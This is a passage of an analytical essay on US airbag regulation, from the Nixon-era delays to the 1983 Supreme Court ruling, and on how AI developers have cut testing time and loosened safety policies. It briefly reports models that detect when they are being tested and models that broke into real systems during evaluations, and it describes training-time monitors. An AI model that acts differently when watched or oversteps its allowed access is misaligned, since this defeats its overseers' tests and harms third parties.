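| Airbag with lap and shoulder belt | 45–55 percent | 51 percent |

In 1984, officials correctly predicted how well airbags would protect drivers who wore belts, but overestimated how well they would protect drivers who didn't. That overestimate mattered because the original case for the airbag was that it would protect people who refused to buckle up. It did protect them, but less than half as well as a belt would have.

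NHTSA found similar results for injuries in its 2001 report. An airbag and a belt together reduced serious injuries by 68 percent, the same as a belt alone, although the airbag added protection against moderate injuries and head injuries. An airbag without a belt reduced serious injuries by 30 percent, but the sample was too small for that result to be statistically significant.

Airbags prevent a modest percentage of deaths, but there are so many crashes that this adds up to many lives. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 28,244 people by the start of 2009, about half of them drivers who were not wearing belts. Its latest estimate is more than 50,000. These totals come from applying the measured percentages to national crash records, because nobody can count the people saved individually, as investigators count those killed by airbags. If the true effect were 10 percent instead of 14,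 the total would be about a third smaller but still far larger than the number of people airbags killed.

### A self-interested warning that was partly right

General Motors was right that airbags could kill children who were too close to them, although it had an interest in delay, twice withdrew this warning when its plans changed, and told NHTSA in 1975 that its airbags had injured nobody. Claybrook was right that airbags would save far more people than they harmed. But the danger to children was not confined to a narrow set of cases, and her prediction that airbags would save many children was wrong for the passenger airbags of the mid-1990s.

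Each side judged the warning largely by who was giving it. It would have been better to require tests with child dummies in Standard 208 in 1979, two decades before NHTSA did. Similarly, if a developer or a rival says that an AI safeguard hurts some of the people it is supposed to protect, the claim needs testing even if it is convenient for whoever makes it.

Whether the airbag was ready also depends on which seat it was for. By 2009, driver's airbags had saved about 23,100 people and killed 100, including the eight children, or about 230 saved for each death. Passenger airbags had saved about 5,100 and killed 196, or 26 saved for each death. A driver's airbag was worth having in 1976, even in a fairly crude form, but a passenger airbag was much harder to justify when only 7 percent of the country's children were properly restrained.

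Gregory's recommendation of April 1976 would have suited this evidence well. He proposed requiring passive restraints for drivers from the 1980 model year and for front passengers two years later, because the driver's side offered the biggest gain. Two years would probably not have been long enough to make passenger airbags safe for children. But by the time most cars had passenger airbags, crashes involving millions of driver's airbags would have shown how dangerous it was to sit too close to one.

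## How lobbying and changes of government delayed the airbag rule

By the time Coleman turned down Gregory's plan in 1976, presidents and their advisers had been influencing the airbag rule for more than five years, at first in secret.

### Ford goes to the White House

In March 1971 NHTSA ordered passive protection for the front seats of every new car built from 15 August 1973. Carmakers had until 3 May to challenge the order in court. On 27 April Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, met President Nixon and his domestic adviser, John Ehrlichman, in the Oval Office for 35 minutes. Nixon secretly recorded the conversation, as he did all his meetings there at the time.

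According to *The Meeting*, a National Archives transcript published by the television series *Frontline*, Nixon described his position before his visitors had made their case. He called his views on pollution and consumer protection "extremely pro-business" and said his administration was often fighting "a delaying action" against rules in those areas.

Ford and Iacocca talked mainly about money. Ford expected safety and pollution rules to add $430 to the cost of a car between 1972 and 1975. Iacocca complained that NHTSA thought another $50 of equipment per car would solve the safety problem, when the true figure was $250. The Pinto, Ford's cheapest car, sold for $1,919, and he predicted that by 1975 it would cost closer to $3,000 than $2,000. He said Japanese companies, which paid $1.50 an hour compared with Ford's $7, would then take the market. He also said that thousands of customers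 wrote to Ford about repairs, but never about safety.

Parts of this case were sound. Ford had nearly finished designing its 1974 cars, and Iacocca said that changing all twelve of its car lines in one year would be very inefficient. He wanted to change a third of them each year for three years. Adams later gave the industry a three-year phase-in, and Dole a four-year one. The danger to out-of-position children was another good reason not to put passenger airbags in every car by 1973, though the only possible reference to it in the audible parts of the tape is a passing mention of a baboon. But Iacocca also dismissed shoulder harnesses as a complete waste of money, and they turned out to protect people better than airbags did.

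Nixon ended by saying that he would not judge the matter "until I hear the other side". He had already heard a little of it from the presidential assistant Peter Flanigan, who wrote in a briefing paper quoted by Albaum that General Motors "has basically said it can comply".

Three days later Ehrlichman telephoned John Volpe, the transportation secretary. Frontline's *Erlichman to Volpe* reproduces the call. Ehrlichman said the President wanted the order suspended that day so that the carmakers would not have to go to court on Monday. He added that Nixon now thought the regulation was unreasonable and that the industry's leaders were "basically our friends". Volpe answered that the newspapers would be furious, that Nixon had not heard both sides, and that Edward Cole of General Motors had told him the company could meet a 1973 deadline. Volpe thought the order was a mistake but agreed to carry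 it out, perhaps by postponing the rule for 30 days.

The carmakers went to court anyway. By 21 June, when Ford attacked airbags in a newspaper advertisement, its appeal was pending.

Volpe kept arguing, and in May he wrote to Nixon by hand, asking him to change his mind. The next day Nixon met James Roche, the chairman of General Motors, who complained that airbags might go off by accident and that the company could not meet the 1973 date with them. Nixon then told Volpe in person that his decision was final. In August Flanigan reminded Nixon that Volpe was to take no action to make airbags compulsory, and that Douglas Toms, the head of NHTSA, was not to discuss them in public.

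Flanigan reported a settlement in September that let carmakers use belts with an ignition interlock until passive restraints became compulsory on 1977 models. Volpe managed to bring that date forward to 1976 models. Flanigan wrote that the companies would say for political purposes that they had wanted a later date, but that they had assured him they found the rule "entirely acceptable". NHTSA published the rule on 1 October 1971, moving the deadline for passive restraints from August 1973 to August 1975.

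### Who thought of the interlock, and who knew about the meeting

These records show that Nixon ordered the delay after hearing from carmakers and over the objections of the responsible secretary, but not that anyone at the White House thought of the interlock. Nader and Congressman John Moss believed that Ehrlichman had ordered NHTSA to accept the interlock after Ford's visit. Nader cited an interview with Toms as confirmation, but Toms had spoken only of the delay. Neither Ford executive mentions an interlock in the audible parts of the tape.

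Ford promoted the interlock repeatedly in 1971, and Iacocca later claimed that he and the company's engineers had developed it, but Peugeot, Renault and two seat belt groups had suggested it to NHTSA in 1970. Albaum infers that it most likely emerged as a way to delay passive restraints while Volpe's department was bargaining with the companies. A memo from Volpe at the end of August supports this. He wrote that Ford and Chrysler hoped to prove that belts with interlocks would save as many lives as passive restraints, and expected the airbag requirement to disappear eventually.

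In September 1994, 23 years after the event, Ehrlichman described Nixon's order under oath in a lawsuit against General Motors. In Albaum's account of the testimony, Nixon also wanted an aide to call the executives, tell them their arguments had impressed him, and ask for a political contribution. Ehrlichman had his handwritten notes and transcripts of the meetings to refresh his memory. Albaum does not say whether anyone made the calls.

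The public learned about all this slowly. Nader and the Center for Auto Safety heard rumours in 1971 and asked Volpe to publish his department's contacts with the White House. He refused, and in January 1972 a court agreed that such papers were internal government correspondence. Sources inside NHTSA had told Nader and Moss part of the story by 1976. According to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*, archivists transcribed the tape under a court order in another suit against General Motors and authenticated the transcript in February 1984, almost 13 years after the meeting. Albaum quoted the memos at length in 2005, 34 years after Flanigan and Volpe wrote them, although other researchers may have found them in the archives earlier.

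The official explanation in 1971 was that carmakers could not meet the deadline without severe financial hardship. That was a real argument, but nobody outside the government could see how much it had influenced the decision, or that Volpe disagreed.

The intervention may not have caused the full two-year delay, because the 1972 court ruling on crash dummies would probably have pushed back the original deadline anyway. The same ruling upheld NHTSA's power to require technology that did not yet exist, which was a serious defeat for the carmakers. The interlock did more lasting damage, because it led Congress to give itself a veto over any future passive restraint rule.

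After winning the 1972 election, Nixon replaced the cabinet members he did not consider loyal. Volpe became ambassador to Italy, and Toms resigned. Their successors, Brinegar and Gregory, had both worked for the Union Oil Company.

### Coleman's trial and its escape clause

Coleman at least argued in public, in a notice of June 1976 (Department of Transportation, 1976). He asked whether a person who chose not to wear a belt faced the "unreasonable risk" that the 1966 car safety act was meant to prevent. He also questioned whether it was fair to make drivers who already wore belts buy a more expensive device that gave them little extra protection, in effect subsidising drivers who did not wear them. But he doubted that every car would have had seat belts if installing them had depended on market demand.

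By the department's estimates, belt laws could save about as many lives as airbags for much less money. If 70 percent of people wore lap and shoulder belts, which cost $60 a car, the belts would prevent 11,500 deaths a year. Front airbags, at $190 a car, would prevent 11,200. This had been the carmakers' main argument for years, and later evidence strengthened it. But the government could not count on 70 percent of Americans wearing belts when no state required it.

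By December Coleman was satisfied that airbags worked and were affordable, so his decision not to require them depended on his view of public opinion, which he based heavily on the reaction to the interlock. Yet the carmakers' association had polled drivers that year and found them less likely to vote against compulsory airbags than against compulsory seat belt use.

Coleman's alternative was a trial of up to 500,000 cars, intended more to win over the public than to collect data. Its terms addressed much of what had gone wrong with General Motors' airbag. Buyers would pay $50 for a driver's airbag or $100 for both front seats, compared with the $315 General Motors had been charging. Ford promised to spend $2 million promoting its airbags, and General Motors $5 million to $15 million. The insurers Allstate and Nationwide offered 30 percent off the medical part of the premium for cars with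 full front airbags.

The carmakers insisted on the right to end the agreements if the department proposed a new passive restraint rule. Coleman accepted this and announced the agreements on 18 January 1977, two days before President Carter took office. Nader had already condemned the trial as another delay. He asked the attorney general to investigate whether the companies had broken antitrust law and whether Coleman had authority to make such contracts.

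### The Adams rule

Carter's transportation secretary, Brock Adams, proposed a new rule in March and agreed with a reporter that the trial was "now out the window". He doubted that the law allowed a secretary to reject a safety rule because consumers might resist it. He also thought the interlock was a poor guide to how people would react to airbags because, unlike an airbag, it forced them to do something. The trial would also have delayed a decision by five to eight years, while cars were getting smaller and more dangerous to crash in.

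Cole, who had retired from General Motors, had written to Haddon in January that only a mandate would get passive restraints "to first base". When Adams's department invited him to testify in April, Cole told Claybrook that "the boys were really pressuring me" and that he would have to ask for more time. She persuaded him to appear, and he told Adams that he favoured passive restraints but that the industry would need six years.

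The rule that Adams issued on 30 June 1977 required large cars to comply from September 1981, medium-sized cars a year later, and all cars from September 1983. Claybrook had recommended starting in September 1980. She said afterwards that Adams's staff had not wanted the rule to take effect during his planned campaign for the Senate, but other NHTSA officials thought the companies needed the time for design and tooling. Under her schedule, large cars with passive restraints would have been on sale before the 1980 presidential election, whereas Adams's schedule allowed a new president to change the rule before any car had to comply.

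General Motors and Ford had better grounds for their complaints about cost than Adams allowed. His department put the price of front airbags at $112, while General Motors said $193 and Ford $235. Consumer prices rose by about 64 percent over the next six years, so those estimates equal roughly $185, $315 and $385 in 1983 dollars. The department's new estimate in 1983 was $320, almost exactly General Motors' earlier figure adjusted for inflation. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) found that, over the whole dispute, carmakers tended to overestimate the future cost of airbags, sometimes intentionally, and the government and campaigners often underestimated it.

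Seven minutes after Adams finished his press conference, Congressman E. G. Shuster of Pennsylvania introduced a resolution to veto the rule. The resolution attracted 162 co-sponsors, but a House committee narrowly voted to set it aside, and the Senate defeated a similar one 65 to 31.

Adams asked the carmakers to continue Coleman's trial so that people could get used to airbags before they became compulsory. Henry Ford II refused, saying the department had already made up its mind. General Motors said it would instead offer airbags on all its large cars before the rule took effect, but it later cancelled that plan. So the airbag's supporters gave up a trial of as many as 440,000 cars with airbags in return for a rule that never took effect. They could not have known who would win the next election, but the trial was a contract, and the companies would have found it harder to get out of without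 a new rule as an excuse.

### From airbags to detachable belts

In 1977 NHTSA expected carmakers to meet the Adams rule by putting airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent.

Carmakers had ordinary commercial reasons to choose automatic belts over airbags. The belts were much cheaper, and Volkswagen was selling hundreds of thousands of small cars with them. The Iranian revolution caused a second oil crisis in 1979, and American buyers turned to small foreign cars. Sales of American-made cars fell from 8.3 million in 1979 to 6.2 million in 1981. Chrysler survived only because the government guaranteed its loans. A company in that position would naturally choose the cheapest device the rule allowed.

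In July 1980 E. M. Estes of General Motors offered to sell airbags as an option on some of the company's large cars if the government delayed the rule by a year and applied it first to small cars, a market that Volkswagen and the Japanese companies dominated. Claybrook and Senator John Warner turned this offer into a compromise that would have required each of the biggest manufacturers to offer airbags on at least one car line.

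The Senate passed the compromise, but the House rejected it twice, the second time by three votes. After Reagan won the election, Claybrook and Warner drafted another version, but Senator Howard Metzenbaum blocked it. Claybrook asked Nader to change Metzenbaum's mind, but Nader refused because the bill would also have weakened the federal bumper standard.

President Reagan had promised to relieve industry of regulation. In February 1981 his transportation secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule, citing the carmakers' financial difficulties. NHTSA delayed it for a year in April and rescinded it in October. Justice White (1983) later summarised the agency's reasons in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. NHTSA still held its earlier view of airbags, but nearly every car was going to have belts that people could detach permanently, and the agency could not reliably predict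 that belt use would rise by even five percentage points. Complying would cost about $1 billion. The agency also feared that consumers who had paid for useless belts would turn against safety rules in general.

This was a reasonable objection to detachable belts, but a much weaker reason to give up on passive restraints, because NHTSA could have stopped accepting detachable belts and kept the rest of the rule.

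### Why insurers paid for the fight

State Farm, the National Association of Independent Insurers and others challenged the rescission in court. Insurers had money at stake because they pay for injuries. In 1976 the Transportation Department cited a suggestion that compulsory airbags would save $1.6 billion a year on car insurance, or about $16 for each of the roughly 100 million cars on the road. A year later Nationwide put the saving at $32.50 a car. Some companies had promised to pass part of the saving on to customers.

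Allstate also took a financial risk on its claims. General Motors feared lawsuits over airbags that failed or hurt someone, and Allstate offered to insure it against such lawsuits at a rate no higher than the rate for cars without airbags. But an IIHS affiliate looked for the savings in 1988 and did not find them.

Insurers and Nader's groups made effective allies because the insurers could pay for research and litigation, and Nader could get into the newspapers. In 1977 insurers, medical organisations and consumer groups formed a committee to defend the Adams rule in Congress, and the car workers' union joined it. But the alliance was loose, and while the insurers defended the rule, Nader and the Center for Auto Safety sued to make it take effect sooner. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative group, sued to abolish it. The appeals court rejected both challenges in 1979, but said NHTSA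 had to consider how the public would react to a safety device.

### What the Supreme Court required

The Supreme Court decided the insurers' case in June 1983, ruling unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by not considering a rule that required airbags alone. The agency's statement did not discuss that option, although airbags had been one of the two main ways to comply with the existing rule and NHTSA still said they were effective. White wrote that if the belts were the problem, the logical response was to require airbags, and that the agency at least had to explain why it would not.

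The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons of their own, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the likely public reaction. The Court refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not relied on them when it made the decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court also found that the industry's preference for belts could not justify dropping the rule. It said carmakers had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade and had lost. Letting them undo the rule by choosing an ineffective belt would defeat the purpose of the 1966 act, which Congress had passed because the industry was not responsive enough to safety concerns.

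The justices split five to four on the belts themselves. White pointed out that a detached automatic belt differs from an ordinary one because, once reconnected, it works automatically again. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore belts at least sometimes, so many might leave an automatic belt connected. NHTSA had not considered this. It had also barely considered a belt that could not be detached but would unspool to let people out after a crash, a design it had approved for General Motors in 1978.

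The majority accepted that an agency may revoke a rule because it is unsure the rule will work. But the agency has to explain the evidence it has, and normally also why it didn't look for more before revoking the rule. NHTSA could have suspended the rule while it studied an airbag requirement.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought NHTSA had adequately explained its decision about detachable belts. He noted that the change of policy seemed to follow from the election of a new president, and called that "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise its programmes. He was right that voters are entitled to a change of policy, and the majority didn't deny it, but a new administration still had to give reasons that fitted the evidence.

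The ruling can be restated as a test for anyone who wants to remove a protection:

- Give the reason when making the decision, and connect it to the evidence.
- If one version of the protection is failing, consider repairing or replacing that version before dropping the whole thing.
- If the reason is uncertainty, explain why removal should come before further study.
- Do not count the fact that companies chose a poor version as evidence that a good one would fail.

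The test applies to agencies because their power comes from Congress. The 1966 act set out the purpose of NHTSA's standards, required the agency to keep a record of its reasoning, and allowed courts to review any order revoking a standard. A company does not need power from Congress to withdraw its own product. It may do so simply because the product loses money, and it normally does not have to explain the decision to a court.

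General Motors' withdrawal of the airbag in 1976 would have passed only part of this test. The company gave a real reason, poor sales. But an obvious alternative was to keep selling airbags on a few models, and in May 1976 Estes told reporters that the company might do this for large cars it had not redesigned. It did not, and nobody could require it to explain why.

### Dole's rule and the campaign for belt laws

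The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering it to require airbags. In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's transportation secretary, issued a rule requiring carmakers to phase in passive restraints from September 1986. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the country's population had passed adequate seat belt laws by 1 April 1989.

This gave the carmakers a strong reason to campaign for seat belt laws, which they had long recommended. In 1976 their association had hired one full-time consultant to coordinate its campaign. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) recounts that top executives of General Motors and Chrysler, including Iacocca, who had moved from Ford to Chrysler, now lobbied state legislators in person. An Illinois lawmaker said he had not seen a bill so heavily lobbied in a long time. Some people accused General Motors of threatening to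 rule out states without a belt law as sites for a new factory. The company called the accusation "absolutely ridiculous".

The campaign met fierce resistance. A Michigan legislator who sponsored a belt law received hate mail comparing him to Hitler, and at least eight states voted such laws down. Other states passed laws that did not meet Dole's conditions, for instance by setting fines below $25. Too few laws qualified, so the passive restraint requirement stayed. Court challenges did not stop it either. Its challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear their case in December 1986, and the Justice Department was still defending the rule after that, but the phase-in had already begun.

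The lobbying was self-interested, but it probably saved many lives. New York officials said belt use there reached 70 percent within a year of the law. Belt laws also covered people in older cars, which a rule for new cars could not. The carmakers had been right about belt laws since the early 1970s, but they did not lobby this hard until a law could spare them the cost of airbags. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor who co-wrote a history of car safety regulation, told Roos that the country "ended up with both airbags and mandatory seat belt use laws".

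Even then, carmakers could comply by installing automatic belts instead of airbags. In December 1991 Congress specifically required airbags through the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, a law mainly about highways and public transport. By then buyers preferred airbags, so carmakers had much less reason to object. The requirement took full effect in September 1998, 29 years after the government first proposed passive restraints.

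## What AI developers have dropped, and whether commercial pressure was the reason

The transcript of Ford's 1971 meeting with Nixon became public almost 13 years later. AI developers often announce their reversals and give reasons on the same day, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. Cuts to testing are less visible, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from staff and contractors who talked to reporters.

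### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to test new models for dangers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A current tester called this reckless. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

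The newspaper cited eight people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and other reports repeated the newspaper's story without adding witnesses of their own. These reports generally linked the cuts to a race against competitors.

OpenAI replied that it used automated tools and tested nearly finished models. Four days after the story, it explained more fully in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. This is a reasonable argument for testing a model quickly if it differs little from the last one, but a weaker defence of the schedule, since OpenAI itself decided how often to release. The company promised that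 experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

In July 2026 some testers told the news site Axios that they had far less time to test models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a large test. The tests have become expensive too. One firm that wanted to build a harder hacking test would have had to buy details of unknown software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

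Commercial haste explains only part of this. Models now score so highly on routine tests that testers need harder ones, and some models can detect when they are being tested. But Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributed the short testing windows and limited access to the testers' dependence on the companies. The companies share their private models voluntarily, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side".

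Testing just before release may also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, had reported that month that OpenAI finished external testing only after "some period of broad internal use". Two of the index's reviewers still judged OpenAI's tests the broadest of any company's, so OpenAI may have been testing for more dangers in less time.

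### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. The company would release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards. A "high" score for persuasion meant the model could change minds about as well as "a country-wide change agent".

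In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off this list. The new list covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, for dangers that needed more research. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

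Under the new criteria in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it did not fit these criteria, and that many of its risks needed solutions at the level of society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found it unconvincing. Fortune (2025) described the change as making a compulsory test for disinformation voluntary.

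Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite, announcing in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it would treat harmful manipulation as a critical capability. The category covers AI that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. So at least one other developer thought the danger was severe enough to track. Google's decision also makes it less likely that competition forced OpenAI to drop persuasion, because Google faced the same competition. There is little public evidence that OpenAI dropped it to save money or speed up a release.

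Competition clearly influenced another part of the revision. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". This is the familiar argument that one company's restraint only moves users to a rival. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

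The new framework was stronger in some ways. OpenAI began to write separate reports on how well its safeguards work. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, called the new version "clearly better", partly because it covered models that misbehave inside the company. The site also called it "totally inadequate". Instead of a "medium" score, OpenAI now required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, and the site complained that the framework did not specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards would do so.

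### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. In wording quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready in time. Anthropic also described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

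Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies for the research group GovAI, list several other changes:

- Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models became a recommendation to the whole industry.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons disappeared from the list of risks, without an explanation.
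- Anthropic no longer promises to make a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job.

Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had, including the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it had switched on in May 2025.

Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Its main example of ambiguity was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

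Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. It argued in the policy that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. So Anthropic admits that competition was a reason, but says that falling behind would harm safety as well as its business. Both concerns favor the same decision, so the decision isn't evidence of which mattered more.

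The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it do so whenever a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

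In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports explain why it is going ahead with a model and cover some models that it uses only internally. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs about the same. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. They still think the revision makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and needs an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

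Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. By 8 July, Anthropic had reached version 3.4, which has the same main parts and an appendix of the same name.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of twelve companies. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had both. Seven months later the Future of Life Institute reported that all four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did.

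The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Anthropic's own documents confirm the finding for that company, but for Google DeepMind and Meta it depends more on the reviewers' judgement.

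One reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Flynn and colleagues, summarizing the company's changes, mention only additions, such as safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research and, from April 2026, a lower warning level for less extreme risks. Both accounts may be accurate, since companies rarely announce what they have removed.

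Meta's policy, as METR quoted it, promised to stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. A reviewer for the 2026 index judged that Meta had retreated from its pause commitments, and the panel criticised Meta for covering a narrower range of risks in its policy. But Meta's framework had become more detailed, and its overall grade rose.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had promised less to begin with. METR found that its policy had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. By July 2026 the index's reviewers complained that xAI had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about release. It is hard to tell how much of this xAI had dropped and how much it never had.

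### Late and missing system cards

In April 2025 OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings about dangerous capabilities "with each frontier model release". A day earlier it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The promise therefore covers only the models that OpenAI considers frontier.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. In both cases people used the model for weeks before they could read how the company had tested it. The delays suggest hurried releases, but the timing alone does not show why the documents were late.

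When Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he was familiar with the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Musk, whose own company publishes the same kind of document, replied, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

Developers have sometimes disclosed dangers earlier than they had to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

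### Looser limits in products

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems. He said the restrictions had made it less useful and enjoyable for many other users, and that new tools would allow OpenAI to relax most of them safely. This case resembles the airbag more closely than the others do, because the company was responding to what customers wanted. But Altman's claim about the new tools was also a safety argument, which would justify the change if the tools worked.

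The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, has sued OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. If the family proves this, the case would connect a dropped safeguard to a death.

The institute gave xAI a failing grade for current harms, citing reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children and to "undress" people in photographs. After an international outcry, the social network X, which carries Grok, said in January 2026 that it had blocked the chatbot from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The company seems to have released a feature without an adequate safeguard and added one later.

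Developers have also relaxed their rules on military use. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned it but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026 as they looked for defence work. The companies had a commercial interest in doing so, though some of their leaders may also believe they should help their country's armed forces. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it gave up a Pentagon contract when the military demanded unrestricted use of its model.

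### Safeguards that developers added

In August 2026, OpenAI made the most expensive addition. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and much of its work on Astra remained paused until it could meet stricter security rules.

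OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. Detectors now continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is a lot for a company short of computing power and time.

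The headline of Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) placed OpenAI's new security measures after the Hugging Face hack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said the measures were not simply a reaction to the hack but part of a broader tightening as models became more capable. Axios also reported that, after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations.

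The 2025 framework had required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company did not halt development entirely, since it continued smaller training runs, but it had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model had such abilities. It was also rewriting the framework, which could make the rules stricter or looser, just as its models were reaching the thresholds. OpenAI has since released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra, which the research group Epoch AI tested in November.

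OpenAI made these changes after an accident, but developers have added other safeguards without one. Google added its manipulation threshold as a precaution. Anthropic says its 2023 policy led it to develop better filters against weapons advice, which suggests that a voluntary promise can have some effect before the company revises it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

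### What the audits measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight commitments made to the US government from 2023 onwards. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

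The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. But the audit measured what companies disclosed better than what they did, because most of the commitments did not require them to publish evidence. A company could protect its weights well, say nothing about how, and still score zero. The audit also scored each company only once, so it could not show whether practices were getting better or worse.

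The Future of Life Institute repeats its audit about twice a year. For the 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded companies in six subjects, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 is an A. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives earlier scores for eight of the nine companies.

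| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
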